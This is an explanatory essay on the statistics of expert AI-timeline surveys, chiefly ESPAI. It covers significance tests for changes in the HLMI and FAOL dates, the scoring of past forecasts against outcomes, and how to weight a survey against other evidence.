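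Apart from any non-response bias, the narrow interval correctly shows how precisely the survey measures the opinion of AI authors, and all 1,714 randomly assigned answers count toward that precision. Clemen and Winkler's result instead concerns how accurately that opinion predicts the future.

The value of r can't be estimated from the survey answers alone, because a shared error moves them all together and leaves the spread between them unchanged. A group that is badly wrong can therefore look the same as one that is nearly right. Estimating r requires forecasts of events whose actual dates are known. A major surprise, such as a new training method or a war over chip supplies, would affect everyone's accuracy, so r may well be higher for HLMI than for events a few months away.

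Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so adding a different kind of forecaster often helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide more information than any number of experts with a correlation of 0.3. Two groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, provide as much information as about 6.5 independent experts, twice as many as either group alone.

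Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence when the forecasters share sources. Grace and colleagues list several other forecasts based on judgement. In 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2039, and the forecasting group Samotsvety had 2043. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, two researchers who write about AI risk, gave 2040 and 2060. These dates are close to ESPAI's 2047, but the people behind them often read each other's work, and some may have used earlier ESPAI results as evidence. Forecasts from explicit models varied much more. One based on comparisons with biological brains gave 2052, one based on simulating a human brain gave 2064, and others gave dates after 2100 or even after 3000. Some of this variation comes from different definitions of the milestone. The rest probably comes from different assumptions, and a survey of researchers who share the same assumptions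 would not reveal it.

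## Telling whether two dates differ

The survey's date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. All three dates have sampling error, so part of each move could come from which researchers happened to answer. Sampling error could also explain part of the gap when two tasks in the same round have dates a few years apart.

### The error of a difference

When two separate groups of people give the two dates, the errors combine as follows:

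standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose task A has a median of 20 years from 25 answers and task B has a median of 12 years from 250 answers. If the answers are as spread out as those for HLMI, the standard errors are 0.238 and 0.075 log-years, and the standard error of the difference is 0.250. A difference in log-years is a ratio in years, so task A is 1.67 times as far away as task B, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 2.72. The interval excludes 1, so the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the two tasks were equally far away, sampling error would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

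The separate intervals for the two tasks nevertheless overlap, since task A's runs from 12.5 to 32 years and task B's from 10.4 to 13.9. This overlap doesn't show that the tasks could be equally far away. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates exceeds the sum of their margins of error. The margin of error for the difference is smaller than that sum, because both errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at once. If the two standard errors are equal, the gap becomes significant at about 2.8 standard errors, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9. Two dates can therefore differ significantly even if their intervals overlap, and they always do if the intervals don't overlap.

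Almost all the error in this example comes from task A. Increasing the number of answers for task B from 250 to 2,500 would lower the standard error of the difference only from 0.250 to 0.239. Adding 25 answers for task A instead would lower it to 0.184.

The formula doesn't apply when the same people give both dates, as they do for ESPAI's four occupations. An optimist gives early dates for both surgeons and truck drivers, and much of that optimism cancels out when one date is subtracted from the other. Resampling respondents, with each person's two dates kept together, and recalculating the gap each time accounts for this. The formula is close enough for comparing two ESPAI tasks, because so few respondents give dates for both.

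### Changes between survey rounds

The table shows how far the 50% dates moved, with a rough 95% margin either way for each change.

| Rounds | Change in HLMI date | Margin | Change in FAOL date | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | 5 years | 28 years later | 44 years |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 4 years | 48 years earlier | 28 years |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years earlier | 3 years | 18 years earlier | 21 years |
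| 2016 to 2024 | 19 years earlier | 5 years | 38 years earlier | 40 years |

All the margins use the slopes and standard deviations estimated earlier for 2023, and the 2024 margins also use estimated numbers of answers. The 2016 and 2022 curves were probably flatter, because their dates were further away, so margins involving those rounds are likely to be too small. If the 2022 curves had the same shape as the 2023 curves, stretched to fit their later dates, the margins for 2022 to 2023 would be about 5 years for HLMI and 40 for FAOL. Both changes would still exceed these margins, though FAOL's only narrowly.

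The HLMI date clearly moved earlier after 2022. The FAOL date changed by more than its margin only from 2022 to 2023, and even that change may be exaggerated. The 2022 date comes from 202 answers and is later than the dates from the surveys before and after it. If chance made it 15 years too late, the rise before it and the fall after it are each overstated by 15 years. Over all eight years, the FAOL date moved 38 years earlier, which sampling error alone could just about explain. The gap between HLMI and FAOL shrank by 13 years in 2024, but that change has a margin of about 21 years.

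Portfolio.hu reports the 2024 dates without mentioning a significance test for either change. By the rough calculation above, the five-year change in the HLMI date is too large to be sampling error, but the 18-year change in the FAOL date could be. The HLMI result would hold even at the maximum standard deviation of 50 points, which would give a margin of about 4 years.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, both 50% dates moved earlier, while both 10% dates moved slightly later. Grace and colleagues list 10% dates for HLMI of 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. For FAOL, they were 2036, 2050 and 2037. The 10% dates moved only two years later for HLMI and one for FAOL between 2016 and 2023, and the 2016 sample was small enough that these shifts may be due to chance.

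A change between rounds can be more reliable than either date. If the wording of the HLMI question makes every round's date ten years too early, the error cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. Error from non-response also cancels if the same kinds of people fail to respond each time. Errors that differ between rounds don't cancel, and the formula doesn't account for them.

### Yuen's test

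Grace and colleagues tested the changes from 2022 to 2023 with Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the answers at each end, often 20%, and averages the rest. It suits answers in years because a few of them are enormous.

The ten hypothetical 50% dates used earlier were 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 500 years away. Trimming 20% from each end removes 5, 8, 60 and 500, and the remaining six average 23.3 years, compared with an ordinary mean of 71.3. Replacing 500 with "never" would leave the trimmed mean unchanged.

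The test statistic is

T = (difference between the trimmed means) ÷ √(d₁ + d₂)

where each group has

d = (n − 1)s² ÷ (h(h − 1))

Here h is the number of answers left after trimming. To calculate the variance s², the analyst replaces each trimmed answer with the nearest one that remains, so the list becomes 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 40, 40. The square root of d is 7.0 years for this panel, while the standard error of the ordinary mean is 48 years.

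Grace and colleagues used the bootstrap version, in which the analyst shifts the two groups so that their trimmed means are equal, then redraws repeatedly from the shifted groups to see how large T gets by chance. The p-value is the share of redraws in which T is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

Grace and colleagues report p = .0001 for HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL. The trimmed mean was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 for HLMI (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4) and 37.5 years shorter for FAOL (95% interval 13 to 62). They don't state in their preprint what share of the answers they trimmed.

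These results make chance a very unlikely explanation for the HLMI change and an unlikely one for the FAOL change. Trimming also removes a possible artefact of how the team coded "never". In 2022 the team recorded that answer as the largest number any other respondent gave, while in 2023 it used a fixed value. This difference alone would have changed an ordinary mean enormously, but it doesn't affect a trimmed mean as long as the share of people who answered "never" is smaller than the share trimmed.

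The test covers only respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, about half of the total, so it does not compare the pooled dates of 2060 and 2047. Answers in the fixed-years framing probably moved in the same direction. Their 2023 date for HLMI was 34 years away, while the combined 2022 date was 37 years away, and the fixed-years date for 2022 must have been further away than that.

A small p-value also can't show why the answers changed. Researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have answered. The team's move from two venues to six can explain little of the change. Authors who had published only at the new venues made up 42% of the 2023 participants and gave nearly the same HLMI date as the rest, so adding them would have moved the combined date by about 0.1 years. Allowing for sampling error, the effect could be as large as 1.5 years of the 13-year change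 for HLMI and perhaps 13 years of the 48-year change for FAOL. The comparison can't rule out effects of other changes, such as the much lower drop-out rate in 2023.

### Did the dates for single tasks move?

The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 tasks. The pooled date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was 1.0 year earlier. Grace and colleagues also compare 18 tasks with the 2016 round, and 15 of those moved later.

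A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if nothing had really changed and each task were equally likely to move either way. For the shift between 2022 and 2023, this is the chance that 32 coin tosses split 21 to 11 or more unevenly. That chance is about 11%, so the shift isn't significant on this test. For a split of 15 to 3 it is 0.8%, which is good evidence that the dates moved later after 2016.

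However, the sign test treats the tasks as independent, like coin tosses, and they are not. Each respondent dates four tasks, so a round that happens to draw many optimists will have early dates for many tasks at once. If general optimism accounts for a third of the variation in answers, as in the earlier partial-pooling example, the two p-values rise from 0.11 to about 0.2 and from 0.008 to about 0.03. A difference in the kind of people who responded would distort the result more. If the 2016 respondents were more optimistic than authors in general, that alone could move most of the 18 tasks in the same direction, and the sign test would treat each task as separate evidence.

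The sign test also ignores how far each date moved. The average change was 1.0 year, with a published standard deviation across tasks of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18. Dividing 2.0 by the square root of 32 gives a standard error of 0.35, about twice the published one, and rounding can't account for the difference. The appendices to the preprint don't explain how Grace and colleagues calculated the published figure. With a standard error of 0.35, the average change is still significant if the tasks are independent (p is about 0.008). Shared respondents could raise the standard error to as much as 0.5, which would make the result borderline.

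Sampling error alone would produce much of the standard deviation of 2.0 years. The date for a task ten years away has a margin of error of about 1.8 years with 250 answers and 3.2 years with the 80 or so it had in 2022, so it would have to move by about 3.7 years for the change to be significant. The date for a task five years away would have to move by about 1.8 years. Chance would therefore scatter the changes with a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 2 years even if every task had really moved by the same amount.

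### Testing 32 tasks at once

An analyst who tests 32 unchanged tasks at the 5% level should expect 1.6 of them to appear to have moved. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%.

Grace and colleagues list the results of Yuen's test for all 32 tasks. Seven have p-values below .05, and all seven moved earlier:

| Task | Years earlier | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
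| Write a best-selling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 | .0038 |
| Translate speech in a new language using subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 | .0072 |
| Transcribe speech in noise and varied accents | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 | .0116 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 | .0258 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 | .0362 |
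| Create a video of a scene from a new angle | 1.9 | 0.2 to 3.7 | .0366 |
| Answer open-ended questions using the web | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 | .0398 |

Seven is well above 1.6. If the tests were independent, chance would produce seven or more in only about one in 1,100 surveys, so the dates for some tasks probably did change. But one or two of the seven are likely to be false alarms, and there is no way to tell which from the list. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving .0016. None of the 32 tasks meets that threshold. The HLMI result would easily remain significant after the correction.

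The HLMI test seems to compare numbers of years rather than calendar dates, since Grace and colleagues describe it as comparing the "predicted time until" a 50% chance. Someone who expected a robot to win the race in 2035 would have answered 13 years in 2022 and 12 in 2023 without changing their mind. If the task tests work the same way, a difference of about one year means no change in the expected date. Of the seven intervals in the table, only those for best-sellers, transcription and unsettled questions lie entirely above one year. The year between surveys may also help explain why 27 of the 32 trimmed means fell, although only 21 of the pooled dates moved earlier. Only 23 of the trimmed means fell by more than a year.

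The occupations show how one group of respondents can produce several significant results. The dates for surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and the occupation that respondents expected to be among the last automated all moved significantly earlier, while the date for truck drivers hardly moved. Of the four named occupations, AI researcher moved the most, by 21.8 years. But everyone who dated the occupations also dated FAOL, and the 2022 sample for these tests was only about 100 people. If that group happened to be unusually sceptical, the four dates that moved significantly and the FAOL date would all have seemed to move earlier in 2023, so these results aren't five separate confirmations of a shift.

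Comparing p-values is also a poor way to decide which tasks' dates moved more than others. The date for writing a best-seller moved by 6.1 years (p = .0038) and the date for folding laundry by 0.7 years (p = .71). Although the p-values are far apart, the difference between the two changes is 5.4 years, with a margin of 5.4 years calculated from their intervals. Even the largest change in the list is therefore barely distinguishable from one close to zero.

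### How certain is a ranking?

Readers often want to know which task comes first or which date moved most, but tasks with few answers are the most likely to top such rankings because their dates have the largest errors. Suppose 32 tasks all have a true median of 8 years, and 16 of them have 250 answers each while the other 16 have 25. The medians would typically run from about 7.0 to 9.1 years for the tasks with 250 answers, and from about 5.3 to 12.2 for those with 25. Both ends of the ranking would be mostly tasks with 25 answers, even though all the true medians are the same. Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving dates based on few answers towards the middle.

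In the 2023 round, every task had a similar number of answers, so small samples should have had little effect on the order of the dates. They affect the order of the changes since 2022 more, because each change also includes the error in the 2022 date. Grace and colleagues' graph of these changes orders the milestones by how far their dates moved earlier. Chance could account for much of the variation, so the largest shifts are probably overstated, and another sample would have given a different order.

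An analyst can use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for each task's rank by resampling whole respondents, ranking all the tasks again in each resample, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

Such intervals would be fairly wide. If the 33 earliest tasks in the 2023 survey are spaced four months apart, and those near the middle have margins of 0.9 years, the task ranked 17th could plausibly be anywhere from 14th to 20th. With 40 answers per task, as in 2016, the range would be about 9th to 25th. A claim that researchers expect one task before another is therefore weak when the two are a few places apart, but safe when they are at opposite ends of the list.

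The bootstrap is less reliable for ranks than for dates, because it treats the observed dates as the true ones. Two tasks with identical true dates will almost always have slightly different observed dates, and the one that happened to be earlier will then come first in more of the redraws. Another problem is that redrawing can only leave the top task in place or move it down. A more cautious method compares a task with each of the others. If 5 of the other 32 tasks are significantly earlier and 20 are significantly later, its rank lies between 6th and 13th. Ranking one task this way takes 32 comparisons and ranking the whole list takes 528, so the analyst needs a stricter threshold than 5%, which makes the intervals wider.

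## What past forecasts show and how much weight a survey deserves

Nobody can check the survey's date for HLMI until HLMI arrives, but the forecast dates for some of the narrow tasks in the first ESPAI round, held in 2016, have already passed. Levermore (2023) scored that round's forecasts for 32 tasks, using the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing. He looked at what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. The survey counts a task as feasible if a top lab could do it within a year, so he compared those results with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

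By his judgement, AI systems had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks. He estimates from the forecasts that the experts expected about 9.

| Forecast probability by 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 | |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 | Generating video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining its own game play |
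| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 | Grouping unseen objects, sorting very large lists, answering factual questions |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | Winning the World Series of Poker |

The four tasks that the experts gave at least an even chance but AI did not achieve were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. Levermore concludes that AI progress had been faster than the experts predicted for text and coding, and slower for games and robotics.

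Levermore summarises the forecasts with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed, so a task given a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counted as 10% between those dates. He thinks this made the experts' score somewhat worse than it should be.

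A score of 0.21 is only a little better than always saying 50%, and 32 tasks are too few to establish even that, since the margin of error is about 0.1 either way. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the experts, though nobody knew that share in 2016. This suggests that the experts did well mainly because they got the overall pace right.

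Levermore also tested whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, by shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random. His one shuffle scored 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one in nine shuffles would score at least as well as the real forecasts, so the experts' ordering was probably better than chance, but the evidence is weak.

In another test, he made all the forecasts 1.5 times later, which gave a score of 0.27, and then 1.5 times sooner, which gave 0.29. He takes this as a slight reason to trust the experts' dates over much earlier or later ones. But the penalty for later dates depends partly on rounding. Thirteen tasks have a 10% date of exactly five years, so a small delay pushes them past the cutoff. Recalculating from the published medians gives the later forecasts a score of 0.27 if any probability below 10% counts as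 zero, but 0.24 if it counts as 10%.

### Was the task achieved?

Readers disputed several of Levermore's judgements in the comments on the forum version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. He first counted StarCraft as achieved, but changed his mind when a commenter pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players but not the very best. He changed "explain its own game play" from not achieved to achieved after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves to him.

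Other disputes were about the wording. The Python task describes a system that receives only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought language models did not qualify, because they had seen sorting code in training. Levermore thought the restriction applied to what the system receives when it does the task, not to its training, and counted the task as achieved.

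He counted the milestone of writing a high-school essay that would get high marks as not achieved, because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays at most 9 out of 20. He later wrote that GPT-4 probably met the standard, but left the score unchanged. Counting the milestone as achieved would have raised the experts' score to 0.24.

Each of these decisions can move the score by 0.025. A strict judge who rejected the Python and transcription results would give the experts 0.16, while a generous one who accepted the essay, and translation as good as a bilingual person's, would give them 0.26. The experts do better under the strict judge, where the lower score is the better one, because they had given these tasks only a 10% chance. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved is 7 to 15.

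Forecasts of when a task will be "feasible" are also hard to score. The experts gave a 90% chance that it would be feasible within six years for AI to beat the best Angry Birds players. AI still hadn't done so, but Levermore thinks this is mostly because no lab had seriously tried. His quick guess was that the top labs would have had a 40% to 50% chance of achieving two of four such tasks if they had tried a year earlier. He suggests that forecasts of what will have happened would be easier to score. But those forecasts would also depend on what companies choose to work on.

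One commenter thought the good result was luck. In the 2022 round, researchers still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached a few months later and at least one that AI had already reached. Levermore agreed that the respondents seemed poorly informed about recent developments, if his own judgements were right.

Scoring the forecasts again would now be much more informative. Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because their earliest date was ten years after the survey. That date passed in 2026, and the median 50% dates for 28 of the 32 tasks have also passed. Judging the tasks again could test the 50% dates directly and show which framing was more accurate.

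### Later forecasts

More recent surveys have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

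The miss may be smaller than it looks. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a later set could be harder. A commenter on the Institute's post noted that the 33% came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had solved one problem each, but three different problems between them. The 95% interval for five out of 15 is about 12% to 62%, so the score has a large sampling error. However, the Institute points out that the question depends on the best score, which can't now end up below 33%.

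The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a similar result. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had clear answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above the forecasts on three benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and pandemics.

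The forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 survey did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
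| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were about right overall, though too low for Cybench. Some were easier to make than they look in the table. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and about two-thirds of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered after that.

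The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI doesn't think this explains the whole error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the corrected start of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

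Forecasts can therefore be too low for one measure of AI progress and about right or too high for another. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found the same pattern: forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. An analyst therefore can't correct the HLMI date by assuming that experts' dates for AI progress are always too late by a fixed factor.

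These results also give little evidence about which HLMI date is right. The AI Digest forecasters mostly came from its newsletter and X followers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than ESPAI respondents did. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did as well as those who expected it sooner, though the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that the forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. Epoch AI gives one reason why both groups could do equally well, which is that someone can agree about next year's scores and still expect HLMI decades later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

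### A few dozen outcomes are a small sample

Outcomes that depend on the same progress are not independent tests of the forecasters. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect a model's general ability. With slower general progress in 2025, most of the five forecasts would have been too high together.

The formula for experts who share errors also applies to tasks with correlated outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3, Levermore's 32 tasks are worth about three independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1, about eight. The closeness of his count of 10 to the expected 9 is also easy to overrate. If the tasks were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecast would typically miss the total by about two. With a correlation of 0.3, it would typically miss by about seven, so coming within one would be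 partly luck.

Using only some of the questions shrinks the sample further. One analysis gave Metaculus a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than always predicting 50%. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* objects that this analysis covered only a small part of the site's AI questions. Its own review of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones found the forecasts clearly better than naive guesses.

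### Do more answers make a better forecast?

A search found no test of whether ESPAI dates were more accurate for tasks with more answers. Prieto made the closest comparison, using 69 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. He measured accuracy with a log score, which is higher when the forecast gave more probability to what happened. The score was not correlated with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question.

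Prieto suggests that adding forecasters may make little difference once there are 25. This is consistent with Clemen and Winkler's formula. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.1, going from 25 forecasters to 100 adds the equivalent of fewer than two independent ones, a gain too small to see in 69 questions. Prieto's result is still weak evidence, because people choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and popular questions may be harder or easier than others.

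The same test would be almost hopeless with ESPAI's tasks. If the researchers' shared error in a date is typically a factor of two, the typical total error would be only about 3% smaller for tasks with 40 answers than for tasks with 20. An analyst would need the outcomes of more than 3,000 tasks in each group to detect that difference.

### Combining a survey with other evidence

Someone who wants a date for HLMI will usually have other evidence besides the survey, such as a model based on trends in computing power. A simple rule treats the survey as one noisy measurement and gives each source a weight in inverse proportion to its variance. With everything in log-years, the formulas are:

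survey variance = shared variance + V/n

survey weight = other variance ÷ (survey variance + other variance)

The other evidence gets the rest of the weight. V is 1.42, the value used earlier for a median of HLMI answers.

Suppose the shared variance is 0.49, which makes the typical shared error a factor of about two. That size is plausible for HLMI because the HLMI and FAOL dates given in 2023 were 24 and 93 years away, each a factor of about two from their midpoint on a log scale, 47 years. Suppose also that the other evidence has a variance of 0.49.

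With 25 answers, the sampling variance is 0.057 and the survey's weight is 0.49/(0.547 + 0.49), or 0.47. With 1,000 answers, the sampling variance is 0.001 and the weight is 0.50, so having 40 times as many answers raises the weight by less than three percentage points.

Sample size has just as little effect on the estimated date. If the survey estimate for HLMI is 24 years away and the estimate from other evidence is 12 years away, the combined estimate is 16.7 years with 25 survey answers and 17.0 years with 1,000. The 95% range for HLMI's arrival is about 6 to 45 years in both cases.

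The number of answers matters more when the shared error is small. In the next table, the uncertainty of the other evidence always equals the shared error alone, so the survey's weight approaches 0.50 as n grows.

| Typical shared error | n = 5 | n = 25 | n = 250 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Factor of 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

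If the error that respondents share is typically a factor of two, sampling error is smaller than the shared error once a survey has three answers. If the shared error is typically a factor of 1.1, it takes about 140 answers for sampling error to become the smaller one. A shared error that small is more likely for a well-defined event a year or two away than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

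Panels of fewer than ten people get somewhat less weight even when the shared error is large. With a typical shared error of a factor of two, the forecast from the nine domain experts who estimated when advanced AI would arrive in the 2022 tournament would get a weight of 0.43. Such panels have rarely been random samples, and the rule does not account for the chance that the nine who answered were unusual.

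The calculation is different if the question is what researchers think, because a mistaken belief that most of them hold is then part of the answer rather than an error. With 25 answers, the 95% interval for the median researcher's 50% date runs from the estimate divided by 1.6 to the estimate multiplied by 1.6. With 1,000 answers, the factor is 1.08. Showing that researchers' views have changed, or that two groups of researchers disagree, takes hundreds of answers, and bias from wording and non-response still applies.

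### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if errors in the other evidence are independent of the survey's. ESPAI's respondents and the people who build models of AI timelines share many of their sources. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the survey and the other evidence still get about half the weight each, but the combined range should be wider. In the example with 1,000 answers, it would run from about 5 to 56 years instead of 6 to 45.

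Both sources must also forecast the same event. A model that predicts when AI will automate AI research can't be averaged directly with a survey about when AI will be able to do every human task. The rule can't account for the possibility that HLMI never arrives, so it applies only to the arrival date, assuming HLMI does arrive.

Another assumption is that the survey's date is as likely to be too late as too early. If researchers' past forecasts of milestones were consistently too late, the analyst should move the survey's date earlier before combining it with anything else. So far, the evidence supports this correction for benchmark scores, but not clearly for anything broader.

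The shared variance is the weakest input because nobody can calculate it from the answers, so anyone who uses the rule should try several values. If the shared variance is 1 instead of 0.49, and the variance of the other evidence stays at 0.49, the survey's weight falls to 0.33 no matter how many people answered.

### Answers go out of date

AI Impacts published the latest ESPAI round in September 2026, more than 18 months after respondents answered it in December 2024. Portfolio notes the delay but adds that it doesn't reduce the answers' importance. That is fair for the findings on risk, which show that researchers' worries are not new, but it is harder to accept for the forecast dates, because so much happened in between. In 2025 alone, the best score on OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, and the combined revenue of three leading companies grew almost fivefold, according to Epoch AI's corrected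 figures.

Researchers' dates have moved quickly between past surveys. The 2022 survey's date for HLMI was 37 years away in 2023, but the 2023 respondents put HLMI 24 years away. The 2023 survey's date was 23 years away in 2024, but the 2024 respondents put HLMI 18 years away. The average squared change in the log of the years remaining is about 0.12. On this rough measure, using a survey that is one round out of date adds as much variance as having only 12 respondents.

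By October 2026, the answers from December 2024 were 22 months old, or about one and a half times the usual gap between recent rounds. If the variance from ageing builds up steadily, it adds about 0.19 to the survey's variance, which lowers the survey's weight in the earlier example from 0.50 to 0.42. Cutting the sample from 1,000 people to 25 lowers the weight by less. The ageing estimate is based on only two changes. Both were towards earlier dates, so a reader might reasonably move the survey's date earlier as well as giving it less weight.

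However, each year that passes without HLMI pushes the forecast later. In the 2023 round, the pooled curve reached 10% in 2027, so respondents on average gave HLMI perhaps a 9% chance of arriving by late 2026. Removing that 9% and rescaling the rest of the curve moves the 50% date from 2047 to the point where the original curve reached 54.5%, at least four or five years later. This adjustment uses only the fact that HLMI hasn't arrived, so someone updating an old survey should combine it with the news about faster progress, which for many people will outweigh it.

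Asking the same people the same question again shows more directly how quickly their answers go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute first did this in its June 2026 report, which repeated a question about AI's overall effect on society from the panel's first survey in summer 2025. ESPAI surveys a new set of authors each time, so it is harder to tell changes of mind from changes in who answers.

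### What are the dates evidence of?

Some readers take ESPAI as evidence that AI is further away than people usually hear. Grilo's forum post, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, bases this argument on Adamczewski's reanalysis, which merges HLMI with the much later dates for FAOL. Grilo also offers a bet to people who expect superintelligent AI soon. He pays $10,000 if a Metaculus question on superintelligence resolves by the end of 2028, and the other person pays him the same amount if it doesn't, both adjusted for inflation.

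The claim about reporting has some support. Six of the seven articles in Adamczewski's sample that quoted either date gave only the one for HLMI, and readers who see 2047 without 2116 get a one-sided picture of the answers. But a fuller picture of researchers' opinions is informative about AI only to the extent that those opinions are accurate, and no past result shows that the FAOL answers are more accurate than the HLMI ones.

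The bet does not depend on merging the two questions, because even the HLMI curve gives only about a 10% chance by 2027. Someone who thinks superintelligence is as likely as not by 2028 therefore disagrees with the average respondent under either wording. A lack of takers wouldn't prove much. One commenter replied that many people with short timelines doubt civilization would keep functioning after superintelligence arrives, so they might win the bet and never be paid. The commenter added that superintelligence might exist in 2027 but go unrecognised until 2030, in which case Grilo would win despite being wrong. Grilo was willing to choose a later date, and to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed its criteria.

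Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in the AI Impacts methodology FAQ that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" and differ so much that most individual answers must be fairly inaccurate. She adds that this doesn't settle whether the group's combined judgement is good. She thinks the right response to the forecasts is often "urgent more dedicated analysis" of the issues they raise, not action based on the exact numbers.

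Grace gives two reasons for surveying experts even if they are poor forecasters. First, people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about its risks to human survival, and a survey can disprove that claim. Second, a government that decides whether to regulate a technology or rush it is already acting on some view of the future. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

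Her first argument is about opinion, so a large and representative sample strengthens it. Her second is about accuracy, which requires only that the survey be better than the alternative. The record so far supports a cautious version of the second argument. The 2016 respondents were roughly right about the pace of progress on narrow tasks, but the evidence covers only six and a half years, and later panels sometimes made large errors.

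On a third view, surveys are mainly a record of what researchers believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists their strength as the ability to "capture the beliefs of domain experts" who know the technical progress and problems first-hand. Murphy and colleagues likewise present their panel as a way to map what experts and the public think and why. A large sample helps most for this use, which does not require assuming that respondents can predict the future.

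A survey may not even be a reliable record of what experts believe. Adamczewski points out in a footnote that, because answers change so much with the wording, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". A researcher who has never thought about full automation may have no date in mind until asked for one. In that case, 1,000 answers give a precise average of how people respond to one wording, and another wording would give a different but equally precise average.

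### Reporting a survey date

A report should give each forecast date with the number of people who answered that question, not just the total number of respondents, and the month in which they answered. It should also note if respondents chose their own questions.

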